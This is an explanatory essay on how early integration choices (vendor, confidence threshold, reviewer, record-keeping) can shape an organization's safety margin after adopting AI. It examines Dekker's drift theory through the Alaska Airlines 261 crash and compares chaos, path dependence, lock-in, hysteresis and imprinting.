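# Sensitive dependence on early integration choices when organizations adopt AI

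## Drift into failure and the place of early choices in it

Sensitive dependence on early integration choices is the claim that, when an organization adopts artificial intelligence, early choices that look minor at the time can set its safety margin for years, in ways that are hard to undo. An integration choice is a decision about how an AI system fits into an organization's work, as distinct from how its developer built the model. Four such choices come up early: which vendor to buy from, how confident the system must be before anyone sees its output, who reviews that output, and how it enters the organization's records. A safety margin is the distance between the way people run a system and the point at which it causes harm, and it includes their capacity to catch errors along the way.

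The phrase "sensitive dependence on initial conditions" comes from chaos theory, where it describes systems in which a tiny difference at the start grows until the outcomes are unrelated. Sidney Dekker, a professor who studies accidents in aviation and elsewhere, used the phrase in his theory of how organizations drift into failure. He developed the theory from cases involving airliners, space shuttles and mortgage securities, not AI. Applying it to an AI installation is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy can be no better than the theory is in its own field.

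### How organizations drift

Drift into failure is the gradual movement of normal work toward an accident, through steps that each look reasonable at the time. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* contrasts this idea with the usual way of explaining a disaster, which is to look for the part that broke or the person who erred. Investigators can always find such parts after a crash, but the people inside the organization saw only ordinary work beforehand, done under ordinary pressure to save time and money.

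On this account, drift continues because managers can see the savings from a change more easily than the added risk. A longer interval between maintenance jobs saves money that an accountant can count the same month. The reduction in safety has no such figure, and as long as the aircraft keep landing, the change seems to have no downside. Each uneventful month then becomes a reason to extend the interval again. The journal article *Drifting into failure* (2014) notes that an older school, man-made disaster theory, called a long stretch of rising, unrecognised risk the "incubation period".

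Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, a book chapter, lists five features of drift:

- Scarcity and competition: every organization is short of something and has rivals, so thousands of daily trade-offs lean toward output and away from safety.
- Small steps: each departure from the accepted norm is slight, and its apparent success makes it the new norm.
- Sensitive dependence on initial conditions: a small difference in how things began can have large effects much later.
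- Unruly technology: engineers can model every part exhaustively and still not know how the whole will behave once people put it to work.
- A protective structure that contributes: regulators, boards and committees work under the same pressures as everyone else and can end up approving the drift they exist to stop.

The third feature rests on the argument that nobody understands the whole of a complex organization. Someone can therefore change the conditions in one part of it for a good local reason and see no consequences, while effects spread through connections that person knows nothing about. Dekker writes that the difference may be amplified or suppressed along the way. Since some small differences may grow and others die out, a manager cannot tell from the theory alone which ones to worry about.

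An "initial" condition here can also arise after a system is already in operation. Dekker's example in the chapter is the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003, and the "starting condition" is a decision to treat strikes by falling foam as a maintenance matter instead of a flight-safety matter. That decision began a chain of events, but the fleet was already flying when people made it. Dekker also discusses early conditions and small steps under a single heading and suggests that a small step may be easy to reverse, which doesn't fit well with the idea that early choices are hard to undo. *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the book, gives a stronger version, in which the potential for drift may lie in some very small event from a time when the system was much simpler. The claim about AI is based on this stronger version.

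### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's most detailed case is the loss of an Alaska Airlines MD-83 on January 31, 2000. The plane was flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, toward San Francisco and Seattle when it crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The MD-83 belongs to the MD-80 series, which descends from the Douglas DC-9 of 1965.

The fault was in the tail, where an airliner's horizontal stabilizer, a small rear wing, holds the nose up or down. On the MD-80, the stabilizer pivots at the back, and a motor raises or lowers its front edge by turning a long vertical screw, the jackscrew, through a nut. The designers made the screw of hardened steel and the nut of a softer bronze alloy so that the nut would take the wear. Grease slows that wear. If the nut's threads fail, nothing holds the front of the stabilizer in place.

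On flight 261 the stabilizer jammed during the climb. The pilots could not tell why, and no checklist required them to land at the nearest airport, so they flew on, mostly by hand, for more than two hours. As they tried to free the stabilizer, the trim motor broke the jam and the aircraft dived from 31,050 feet. They recovered, but about ten minutes later the last parts holding the tail in position gave way. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, about 90 percent of the thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off, and dry residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the threads.

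The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the accident on insufficient lubrication. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, named three contributing factors: the airline had extended the interval between lubrications, it had extended the interval between wear checks, and the aircraft had no device to prevent catastrophe once the threads were gone. The FAA had approved both extensions. The steps below come from that letter and the NTSB's full accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003).

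| Date | Lubrication at Alaska Airlines | Wear check at Alaska Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | every 700 flight hours | every 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | every 500 | no change |
| 1988 | every 1,000 | every 26 months (about 6,400) |
| 1991 | every 1,200 | no change |
| 1994 | every 1,600 | no change |
| 1996 | every 8 months (about 2,550) | every 30 months (about 9,550) |

Some of these steps hardly looked like decisions about the jackscrew. The wear check was tied to the "C check", a periodic heavy inspection. When the airline asked to lengthen the interval between C checks in 1996, it offered the maintenance histories of five aircraft, and nobody considered the wear check separately. The change in the lubrication interval from flight hours to months also looks clerical, but threads wear with flying, so once the aircraft flew more each month, the threads wore more in the same eight months.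 Alaska was the only American airline that set this interval by the calendar with no cap on flight hours.

When the airline extended the lubrication interval for the last time, it could point to the manufacturer, which had just raised its own recommendation to 3,600 hours. The people who wrote that recommendation had not considered the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change.

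The two extensions made each other worse. Boeing estimated that the whole lubrication task took about four and a half person-hours, but the mechanic who last did it on the accident aircraft thought it took about one. Some lubrications will therefore be done poorly, and when that happens, the interval determines how long the nut runs on old grease. The wear check was there to catch the resulting wear.

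In September 1997 mechanics measured the play between the screw and nut at 0.040 inch, the permitted limit, then measured again, got 0.033, and released the aircraft. This would have been harmless at the expected wear rate of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours, which should have added about 0.009 inch of play. But the NTSB estimated that the threads begin to slip at about 0.093 inch, so the real wear rate must have been several times higher. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's interval of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, mechanics would have measured the nut again at least 1,800 hours before the accident.

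This is why a safety margin has to include the capacity to catch errors. A Boeing manager testified that the nut's threads were more than 15 times as strong as the design loads required when new, and still 10 times as strong at the 0.040-inch limit. But the board noted that where engineers understand how a part fails, standard practice leaves time for two complete inspections before the predicted failure, so that one can go wrong; Flight 261 had no such margin.

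### Where the record differs from the story

Dekker (2011), in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, describes the lubrication interval as only ever increasing, from 300 hours to 2,550. The accident report confirms the final figure and most of the steps, but the increase was less smooth.

A 1964 Douglas design document gave the figure of 300 to 350 hours, but the manufacturer's first maintenance planning guide already gave 600 to 900. The first doubling therefore took place between two of the manufacturer's own documents, and Alaska Airlines' records start at 700. Dekker also has the interval rising to 1,000 hours in 1987, but the NTSB found that the airline shortened it that year, from 700 to 500. A theory of steady drift has to account for an airline under competitive pressure once tightening its own rule. The interval for the wear check was 5,000 hours from the start, not the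 2,500 from which Dekker measures its drift.

The claim that nobody broke any rules holds up reasonably well for the maintenance intervals, but it is too generous to the airline's maintenance as a whole. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) quotes an FAA spokeswoman as saying that the agency's approval of the intervals fell "well within industry norms". In 1997, however, staff switched the jackscrew to a different grease without the approval that the airline's own procedures required, and neither the former nor the current director of engineering could explain how the change had gone through. The board ruled out the new grease as a reason for the wear, but "normal people doing normal work" does not quite describe an unapproved switch.

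None of this refutes the case. The intervals did lengthen about fourfold and twofold in eleven years, by steps that seemed small to those who approved them. But Dekker's account may be too neat, since he assembled it after the crash, when everyone knew where the steps led.

### What was there at the start

The lengthening intervals are an example of the second feature, small steps. For the third, Dekker goes back to the 1960s and dates the beginning of the drift to the first flights of the DC-9. The 2011 paper describes later safety as sensitively dependent on two conditions from that period. A third condition, the single jackscrew, appears in the paper's description of the machinery.

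One early choice concerned certification. Regulators approved the DC-9 in 1965 under rules last amended in 1962. When they certified the MD-80 in 1980, systems that had changed little since the DC-9 did not have to be certified again, including the trim system, which contains the jackscrew. The old rules therefore still applied to that part of the Boeing 717, the newest member of the family. This may have mattered, because the 1962 rules required the aircraft to stay safe after any "reasonably probable single failure" of the system that moves the stabilizer, while the current rule covers any single failure. Boeing's engineers told the board that losing the threads to wear was not a reasonably probable single failure. The *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*, from a party to the investigation, argues that the newer rules would not have stopped the design, citing FAA testimony from December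 2000 that the jackscrew assembly would also meet present-day requirements.

The label on the part is the more striking condition because it is so small. Certifiers classified the load-bearing section of the assembly, including the nut, as "structure" rather than as a "system". Structures had to pass strength tests, while systems had to undergo a safety analysis of what happens when each element fails. The label therefore exempted the nut from an analysis that might have considered what happens when its threads fail. This seems to be a tiny difference that had an enormous effect.

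Classifying the nut under the systems rules would probably not have changed its design. An FAA certification engineer testified that even if those rules had applied, the analysis would not have considered wear, because nobody had the data to put a failure rate on it. The NTSB thought the rules should have covered the nut, but called it "unclear" whether the design would have been different. Dekker concedes the point in a parenthesis.

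The single jackscrew seems the early choice most likely to have mattered. The DC-9's predecessor, the DC-8, had two. On the DC-9, Douglas relied instead on a rod inside the screw and on two separate spirals of thread, so that if one failed the other would carry the load. The board pointed out that both spirals carry load all the time and wear together, so the second gives no protection against wear. The FAA lists a 1997 case in which the nut threads on a DC-8 stripped completely, and classes it as an incident, not an accident. The agency does not describe how the flight ended, but this single case is the closest the record comes to a comparison of the two designs. The jackscrew still fits the theory poorly, because the theory concerns small differences and any engineer would expect removing one of two jackscrews to matter.

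The history of the jackscrew also weighs against treating the crash as the result of the initial design. Douglas had expected a jackscrew to last 30,000 hours with no inspection for wear, but within about a year operators reported six that were wearing at roughly six to seven times the predicted rate. The company corrected the error by hardening the screw and introducing the wear check, but that correction later eroded.

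Other operators also shared Alaska Airlines' starting conditions, since the manufacturer delivered more than 2,300 aircraft across the four related models. Alaska differed later, in having the second-longest wear-check interval of any operator. At Hawaiian Airlines, grit in the grease wore out two jackscrews in succession on the same DC-9, one of them at 15 times the expected rate. The airline removed both because of their high wear measurements. The starting conditions explain why the loss of the threads was fatal, but not why this nut lost its threads while others that were wearing very fast came off the aircraft in time.

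### Two terms for one accident

The 2011 paper has a section on "path-dependence", which covers the lengthening of the lubrication interval, and another on "sensitive dependency on initial conditions", which covers the 1965 certification. Both sections concern flight 261. Dekker does not explain how the two ideas differ. Path dependence requires only that later outcomes, or their probabilities, depend on earlier events.

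If anything, the labels look reversed. A rule from 1962 still applied to new aircraft decades later because nobody had to reopen it, but it had not grown into anything larger. Amplification appears in the other section, where Dekker observes that one missed lubrication does little harm when the interval is 350 hours and may do a great deal when it is 2,550. There a small lapse does have larger effects, because the longer interval made the aircraft less tolerant of it. But the airline reached that interval thirty years after the design.

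The choice of term has practical consequences. If early choices merely persist, an organization can list them, work out what reversing each would take, and decide which to reverse. But the list is of little use if tiny differences among the choices grow unpredictably, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

### The four choices in an AI installation

This example illustrates the four choices with a hypothetical hospital and made-up numbers. The hospital buys software that scores each head scan from 0 to 1 for signs of bleeding.

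The hospital first chooses a vendor, preferring a product that connects to its existing image archive over a slightly more accurate one that does not. Three years later, its staff training, audit scripts and work queues all depend on that vendor's format.

The next choice is the confidence threshold, the score an output must exceed before the software shows it, flags it or acts on it. The default is 0.7, and the project team keeps it because they have no local data to justify another figure. At that setting the software misses 8 of every 100 bleeds. Lowering it to 0.5 would reduce that to 4 but double the number of flags.

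Someone must then review the flags. Senior radiologists are busy, so at night the most junior doctor on duty does it. The arrangement is meant to last until staffing improves.

Last, the output has to enter the record. The software drafts a sentence for the radiology report, and the doctor accepts it with one click. Nothing in the stored text marks the sentence as machine-written, so a colleague who opens the file a year later cannot tell whose judgment it was.

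The jackscrew case suggests a rough way to sort these choices by how hard they are to change. After the crash, regulators cut the lubrication interval to 650 hours in about two months. Nobody could have fitted a second jackscrew that quickly, and almost three years later the NTSB was still asking the FAA to identify a fail-safe device and require it if practicable. A threshold is like the interval, because someone with the right access can change it in a minute. A vendor's format, or years of unmarked text in patient files, may be harder to change, more like the jackscrew. But people will not necessarily move an easily changed setting back toward safety. Alaska Airlines changed its lubrication interval five times before the accident, and four of those changes made it longer.

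## How chaos, path dependence and lock-in differ

Dekker, like other writers, treats "sensitive dependence" and "path dependence" as one idea. But economists, who also introduced the term "lock-in", mean something different by "path dependence" than mathematicians mean by "sensitive dependence". The ideas lead to different expectations about whether anyone could have foreseen the effect of an early choice, whether that effect grows, and whether reversing the choice would undo it.

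### A gap that doubles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos*, sustained research into chaos began with a 1963 paper by Edward Lorenz, who noted that very small changes in a weather model's starting values could change its results enormously. Besides this sensitivity, chaotic systems are deterministic, meaning the same state always leads to the same history, and nonlinear, meaning effects need not be proportional to causes. Because chance plays no part, two copies that start in exactly the same state stay identical forever.

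Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x) is enough to produce this behaviour. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by a thousandth.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
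| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.808 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap shrinks when the two values are near the middle of the range and grows by a factor of almost four when they are near the ends. On average it doubles at each step, which can be seen by writing x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1−x) equals sin²(2θ), so each step exactly doubles the angle θ, and the difference between the two angles doubles too. The starting values correspond to angles about a sixteenth of a degree apart. Ten doublings multiply that difference by 1,024, to about 64 degrees, while the whole range of x from 0 to 1 spans only 90 degrees. After that the gap between the values cannot keep growing, and knowing one value no longer helps to predict the other.

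Measuring the starting value more precisely helps very little. If the two values initially differed by a millionth instead of a thousandth, they would stay close for only about ten more steps.

Nonlinearity alone does not produce this sensitivity. If the 4 in the rule becomes a 2, the rule is still nonlinear and deterministic, but both sequences approach 0.5, and after three steps the gap between them has shrunk to about a hundred-thousandth. So even if a hospital or an airline is a complex, nonlinear system, small early differences in it may not grow.

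A small cause with a large effect is also not enough to establish chaos. The encyclopedia takes two examples from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one, a cone balanced on its tip falls in whichever direction the slightest nudge sends it, but it is unstable only at that one point, whereas a chaotic system is usually unstable almost everywhere. In the other, a roofer drops a tile that kills a businessman on his way to work, who would have lived if he had left home slightly earlier or later. Many people would feel that this has nothing to do with chaos, but accident investigations regularly find such events, and it is tempting to cite them as sensitive dependence.

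Strictly, chaos is a property of mathematical models, so calling a real system chaotic assumes that a chaotic model represents it faithfully. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, but nobody has comparable equations for a radiology department. Calling a department chaotic is therefore at best a metaphor until someone measures how initial differences grow or shrink over time.

### An urn that favours what came before

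The standard example of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. The proportion of red eventually settles, and before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share of red stays at 2/3 from then on. This is because, in an urn with r red balls among n, the next draw is red with probability r/n, which raises the share to (r+1)/(n+1), and otherwise the share falls to r/(n+1). The probability-weighted average of the two is r/n again. The final share of red therefore averages 2/3 over many urns that began with a red draw and 1/3 over those that began with blue.

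Individual urns vary a great deal around that average. After a first red draw, the final share of red is distributed like the larger of two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The first draw matters a lot, but blue still ends in the majority a quarter of the time, because the chance that both numbers fall below one half is ½ × ½.

In the chaotic rule, a gap of a thousandth grew until it was as large as the range allowed. In the urn, the difference between the red-first and blue-first averages is a third after one draw and still a third after a million. Even two urns with the same first draw will usually finish with different shares, because every later draw is also random.

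Undoing the first draw soon makes little difference. If the urn holds 68 red balls and 34 blue after 100 draws, taking out the red ball added at the first draw leaves 67 red balls out of 101, and the red share falls from 66.7 to 66.3 percent. The change is small because most of the first draw's effect now lies in the balls that later draws added.

### Odds are not magnification

Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) lists five common misunderstandings of path dependence, including the belief that early path dependence is the same as sensitivity to initial conditions. Page reserves "extreme sensitivity" for deterministic systems, where applying a rule repeatedly magnifies a small difference. Under early path dependence, early random outcomes change the probabilities of later ones but do not determine them. In the common law, Page's example, courts give weight to precedent, so early rulings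 make similar rulings more likely later, but judges sometimes overturn old decisions.

Most claims about early AI choices resemble Page's example of the courts. To say that giving night-time review to the most junior doctor makes a thin safety margin more likely three years later is to make a claim about probability. Calling this sensitive dependence adds a much stronger claim, that a barely noticeable difference between two hospitals' arrangements would grow until their safety margins were unrelated.

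Economists have also blurred the distinction, so Dekker's usage is fairly common. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* defines the varieties of path dependence as possible results of a process that shows "sensitive dependence on initial conditions". A later paper, *Path dependence in an evolving system* (2023), attributes some of the change in meaning to writers who replaced the early mathematical definition with verbal ones.

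Page also points out that the Pólya urn is not path-dependent in the strict sense. The sequences red, red, red, blue and blue, red, red, red each have a probability of 1/20. Both leave four red balls and two blue, so the chances for later draws are the same after either. The urn depends on which events occurred but not on their order. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and keeps "path-dependent" for processes in which the order can matter as well. Early draws do have more influence than late ones. The first moves the expected final share by 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one. But draws affect the urn's future only by changing the count of balls, so the history adds no information once the count is known.

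If a hospital resembles the urn, an auditor only needs to inspect its current state, but if order matters, the auditor also needs to know the order in which things happened. For example, two departments may have the same software and the same number of reviewers, yet differ because the reviewers in one learned to read scans before the software arrived and those in the other learned afterwards.

Page also distinguishes the next outcome from the long-run one. If the urn is changed so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw still depends on the earlier ones, but the mix always approaches half red and half blue. Evidence that last year's decision affected this year's results therefore does not show that it will matter in ten years. The ergodic theorem, a result in probability theory, gives three conditions under which a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it began: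 it has a limited number of states, the rules for moving between them stay the same, and some route leads from every state to every other. Anyone who thinks an early choice fixes a safety margin permanently has to say which of these conditions fails.

A claim about "years" is easier to defend. The theorem doesn't limit how long it takes to reach the long-run pattern, and people can be harmed in the meantime. Page concedes that it can take so long that the pattern is meaningless as a prediction.

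### How one option takes over

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it costs more than staying, even if another would have been better. The best-known account of how it can come about is a model by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half the adopters are of type R and naturally prefer A. The other half are of type S and naturally prefer B. The payoff to each also depends on how many people have already chosen each technology, n_A and n_B:

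| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The natural preferences mean that a_R is larger than b_R and b_S is larger than a_S. r and s are how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. They are positive when a technology improves with use or when users benefit from others using it too. Each new adopter chooses whichever option has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it.

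At first both types follow their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random, like a running score of coin tosses. But an S-type will switch to A once a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, which happens when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

The R-types already preferred A, so from then on everybody chooses it and its lead can only grow. B takes over in the same way if its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Until one of these happens, the lead moves like a running score of coin tosses, which eventually crosses one of two fixed limits, so one technology ends up with all the new adopters.

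The economic historian Puffert gives a numerical example. Each type of adopter gets 10 from its favourite technology and 8 from the alternative, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. A lead of 20 adoptions therefore offsets the 2-point preference, and lock-in occurs when one technology leads by more than 20. From a level start, that takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. The first adoption raises the chosen technology's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent, a smaller effect than the story of lock-in by small events might suggest. A lead of ten raises it to roughly three in four.

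Arthur defines a "small event" as one outside an observer's knowledge. In the model, the observer knows every payoff but not the order in which people arrive, and so can predict that one technology will win, but not which. The winner becomes easier to predict as its lead grows, whereas under chaos forecasts get worse with every step. Once the lead passes the lock-in threshold, a small subsidy to the losing technology no longer changes the outcome, and the subsidy needed to change it rises with each new adoption.

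Arthur then remarks that the most common real case fits none of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day. Conditions change, but by then users and other equipment have adapted to the technology, and better alternatives cannot get established. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This account involves no random walk and no trivial event that grew. The hypothetical hospital's dependence on its scan-software vendor looks much more like this case than like the model.

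The choice can also outlast everything the organization first bought. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle. As Puffert points out, none of the early gauge-specific equipment is still in use, but more than half the world's railway routes have that gauge. The gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service.

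Self-reinforcement means that making a choice increases the advantage of keeping it. Finding it does not prove that a different start would have led to a different outcome. Page and Arthur interpret the early history of the car in opposite ways. In Arthur's account, petrol gained a small, temporary lead over steam between 1896 and 1898 that later became impossible to overcome, although steam might have been the better technology with equal development. In Page's account, petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from growing use, but petrol benefited so much more, partly because people could carry fuel to farms, that it would probably win almost every time if history ran again. Researchers can't rerun the 1890s, but with smaller systems they can approximate a rerun by starting parallel groups differently and observing how they develop.

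Page adds that choices depend on history mainly because they use up money, time, space or attention that the alternatives need, and that this exclusion often matters more than popularity. If buying one technology never made another less attractive, each could spread in its own time, and the order of purchases would not affect the final outcome. An organization that could run two AI products side by side with little extra money or effort would have much less to fear from picking the wrong one first.

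### Whether a better choice was available

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often persist, but they doubt that this persistence is usually a mistake. They classify cases by what people knew and what they could have done.

In first-degree path dependence, a choice is hard to reverse but no worse than the alternatives. For example, someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, either at the start or later, but did not.

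They use the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats to show how the same history can fit all three descriptions. If the formats were equally good, VHS's victory did no harm. If Betamax was better but this became clear only later, buyers have something to regret but made no error. If most buyers already preferred Betamax and chose VHS only because they didn't know that others felt the same, the market failed. They argue that VHS actually won because its larger cassette held more tape and buyers wanted longer recordings.

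Liebowitz and Margolis direct their main theoretical criticism at another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises three times as fast with each adoption. Each adopter in turn picks A, although a large enough group would all do better with B. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that whether this loss is avoidable depends on who knows the payoffs. If the adopters know them and expect enough others to follow, they will choose B. If nobody knows them, the loss is unfortunate but unavoidable. Someone who knows that B is better could profit, for instance by buying the rights to B and selling it cheaply to the first customers. The loss is avoidable only if such a person exists and fails to profit from the knowledge.

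Puffert replies that most of the cases people cite involve poor foresight, and that defenders of path dependence were never mainly concerned with market failure. Lock-in is sometimes interesting because it happens before anyone has learned what the options are worth.

Liebowitz and Margolis's test carries over well to safety, but their optimism about correction seems not to. For the hypothetical hospital that kept its default threshold of 0.7, the test is whether it could have checked the setting against its own old scans. If a month's work would have revealed the missed bleeds, a better choice was attainable, and "we had no local data" is a poor defence. The optimism, however, depends on someone gaining from the correction. The owner of a better video format can discount it early and recover the money from later customers. A hospital that restores a lost safety margin has fewer accidents,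 but it may never be able to count the ones it prevented, and the patients who benefit had no part in the purchase.

### Accidents of history, or people with plans

Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, thought that management researchers applied the term "path dependence" to almost anything. They wanted to distinguish path dependence, a self-reinforcing historical process, from its outcome, lock-in. Their definition is strict. The starting conditions must be too weak to determine the result. A contingent event, one that is unpredictable and serves no purpose, then selects the path. Self-reinforcement keeps the process on that path, and lock-in follows unless an outside shock intervenes.

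They require weak starting conditions to distinguish path dependence from deterministic processes that are highly sensitive to where they begin. Page makes the same distinction in a different way. By this standard, many AI integration choices would not begin a path-dependent process. A hospital that picks a vendor after a six-month tender, for example, has not selected it by accident. A default setting that nobody looked at is closer to the kind of accidental start they require.

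Durand and Vergne also recommend simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies over historical case studies. The writer of a case study has considerable freedom to decide which event was the accident and when lock-in began. The same criticism applies to Dekker's account of Flight 261.

Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, object that this picture leaves people with nothing to do except wait for a shock. They argue that people make paths, and that what looks like luck from outside may have been effort. Durand and Vergne cite the electronics pioneer William Shockley's return to Palo Alto in the 1950s as good fortune, but Shockley had tried and failed to find suitable investors on the East Coast, and Frederick Terman was working to build an electronics industry around Stanford. Garud and colleagues also deny that self-reinforcement simply happens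 to people, since companies subsidize early users and form alliances to start it. They regard lock-in as temporary, because how locked-in something looks depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

They are persuasive about vendors, who have a strong incentive to make their products hard to leave and won't rely on chance to do so. They also suggest that people who fear a vicious circle can guard against it by setting up "discrediting" mechanisms in advance, which are checks meant to challenge settled beliefs. They report that the technology company Infosys did this. For an AI system, such a check might be a regular date on which someone has to argue for changing the threshold.

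But their view is difficult to test, because if every lock-in is provisional, no amount of persistence can refute it. Where safety is concerned, even a lock-in that lasts only a couple of years may do all its harm before anyone reshapes it. The jackscrew nut on Flight 261 failed a little over two years after its wear was measured as within limits.

Garud and colleagues also think that "initial conditions" depend partly on how the story is told, because people decide afterwards where it began. Dekker could start the history of Flight 261 in 1965, 1985 or 1996, and each starting date would make a different decision look like the decisive one.

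### When going back is not enough

Lock-in makes a change hard to reverse. With hysteresis, people do reverse the change, but the system does not return to its former state.

Lock-in can occur in any system with two stable states. A simple mathematical example has a state x that changes at the rate h + x − x³, where h is an outside pressure. With no pressure, x can rest at −1 or +1. If x starts at −1 and h rises slowly, x creeps upward until h passes about 0.385. The lower resting place then disappears, and x jumps to about 1.15. When the pressure is removed, x settles at +1 and stays there. To get x back to −1, h has to fall below about −0.385.

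A hypothetical team reviews AI outputs, again with made-up numbers. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers regularly find errors, which persuades managers that the time is well spent. Managers then cut the time to four minutes. The reviewers find almost nothing, everyone concludes that there is little to find, and careful checking stops. Going back to ten minutes does not revive it, because the reviewers no longer expect errors and skim anyway. It takes fifteen minutes a case and a run of planted mistakes to bring careful checking back.

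Small differences can matter greatly in such a system, but only near the dividing line, as with the balanced cone. In the equation with no pressure, a start just below zero ends at −1 and a start just above zero ends at +1. Starts at 0.5 and 0.6 both end at +1, so the difference between them disappears. An organization therefore has much more reason to worry about details if it is near the line.

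Imprinting is a rival explanation in which a young organization takes on features of its surroundings during a formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change. A firm founded when clerks kept paper files may still route approvals as though paper had to move between desks. The early conditions can be strong and obvious, whereas Durand and Vergne require weak ones. Imprinting needs no amplification, and an old feature may survive simply because nobody reconsiders it. For an AI system, the formative period would be the pilot project, when a few people write the procedures that everyone else later inherits.

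### Three questions for any early choice

These ideas overlap, and a real case can involve several of them at once. Three questions separate them fairly well:

1. Could people have foreseen the direction of the choice's effect?
2. Does the gap between two organizations that chose differently grow, hold or fade?
3. Does reversing the choice restore the safety margin?

| | Direction foreseeable? | Gap between two organizations | Does reversal restore the margin? |
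|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive dependence | Only for a short time | Grows until the outcomes are unrelated | No; a reversal is one more disturbance with unknown effects |
| Path dependence, as in the urn | As a matter of odds | Holds on average | Only a little, once later events have built on the choice |
| Lock-in | Increasingly, as one option pulls ahead | May grow at first, then holds | Often, if someone pays the cost of switching |
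| Hysteresis | Yes, if people know where the dividing line is | Holds across the line, fades on either side of it | No, unless people go back further than they came |
| Imprinting | Often | Holds | Often, if anyone thinks to do it |

Sensitive dependence requires a tiny initial gap that grows in a direction nobody could have predicted. A growing gap alone doesn't indicate chaos, since the gap also grows in Arthur's model while one technology is taking over. If the direction of growth is predictable, a manager can act on it, and self-reinforcement is the better description.

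A gap that fades would count against the whole claim. Hospitals with different thresholds or vendors would be drifting toward similar margins, perhaps because the same regulators, staff shortages and software updates act on all of them. The early choice would then have had little effect beyond the first year or two.

Imprinting describes the certification of the DC-9 better than sensitive dependence does. The first two questions have fairly clear answers here. People could have foreseen the direction of the effect, because exempting the jackscrew nut from a safety analysis can only reduce the chances of finding its weaknesses. Nothing in the record suggests that the effect grew between 1965 and 2000, although every operator flew under the same certification, so there is no second group to compare. Reversing the exemption would probably not have restored much, because wear data was lacking.

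## Vendor selection

A buyer can compare AI vendors on price and accuracy before signing a contract. Other consequences of the choice are harder to compare, and they tend to matter more after a few years, once staff and other software have adapted to the vendor's product.

If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor usually decides when to update or retire it. An update could change the scores that the hypothetical hospital's software gives to the same scans, so the software might miss a different share of bleeds even though the threshold is still 0.7. A contract that lets the hospital stay on its current version would only delay the change, and the hospital would go without fixes in the meantime.

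The vendor also decides which settings a customer can change. One product may let the hospital adjust the threshold itself, while another may require it to ask the vendor's engineers. Vendors of general-purpose models may forbid certain uses or train the model to refuse them.

To find out how many bleeds the software misses, the hospital needs the score for every scan, including those the software did not flag, and a record of which version produced each score. It may also need the right to show those records to an outside auditor. If the hospital doesn't ask for this at the start, the logs may not be kept, and a later contract can't recover them.

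Staff write prompts, templates and scripts to suit one product. They also learn which outputs to distrust, for instance that the software tends to mistake calcium deposits for blood. Budgets don't list that knowledge, so people easily leave it out when they estimate the switching cost, which is everything an organization must spend or lose to replace a supplier.

### A forced switch

In 2026 a political order forced the US Department of Defense to replace Anthropic as an AI vendor on its classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024. Until early 2026 its Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. The company announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Air Force Times reported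 that Claude quickly became part of the military's daily work.

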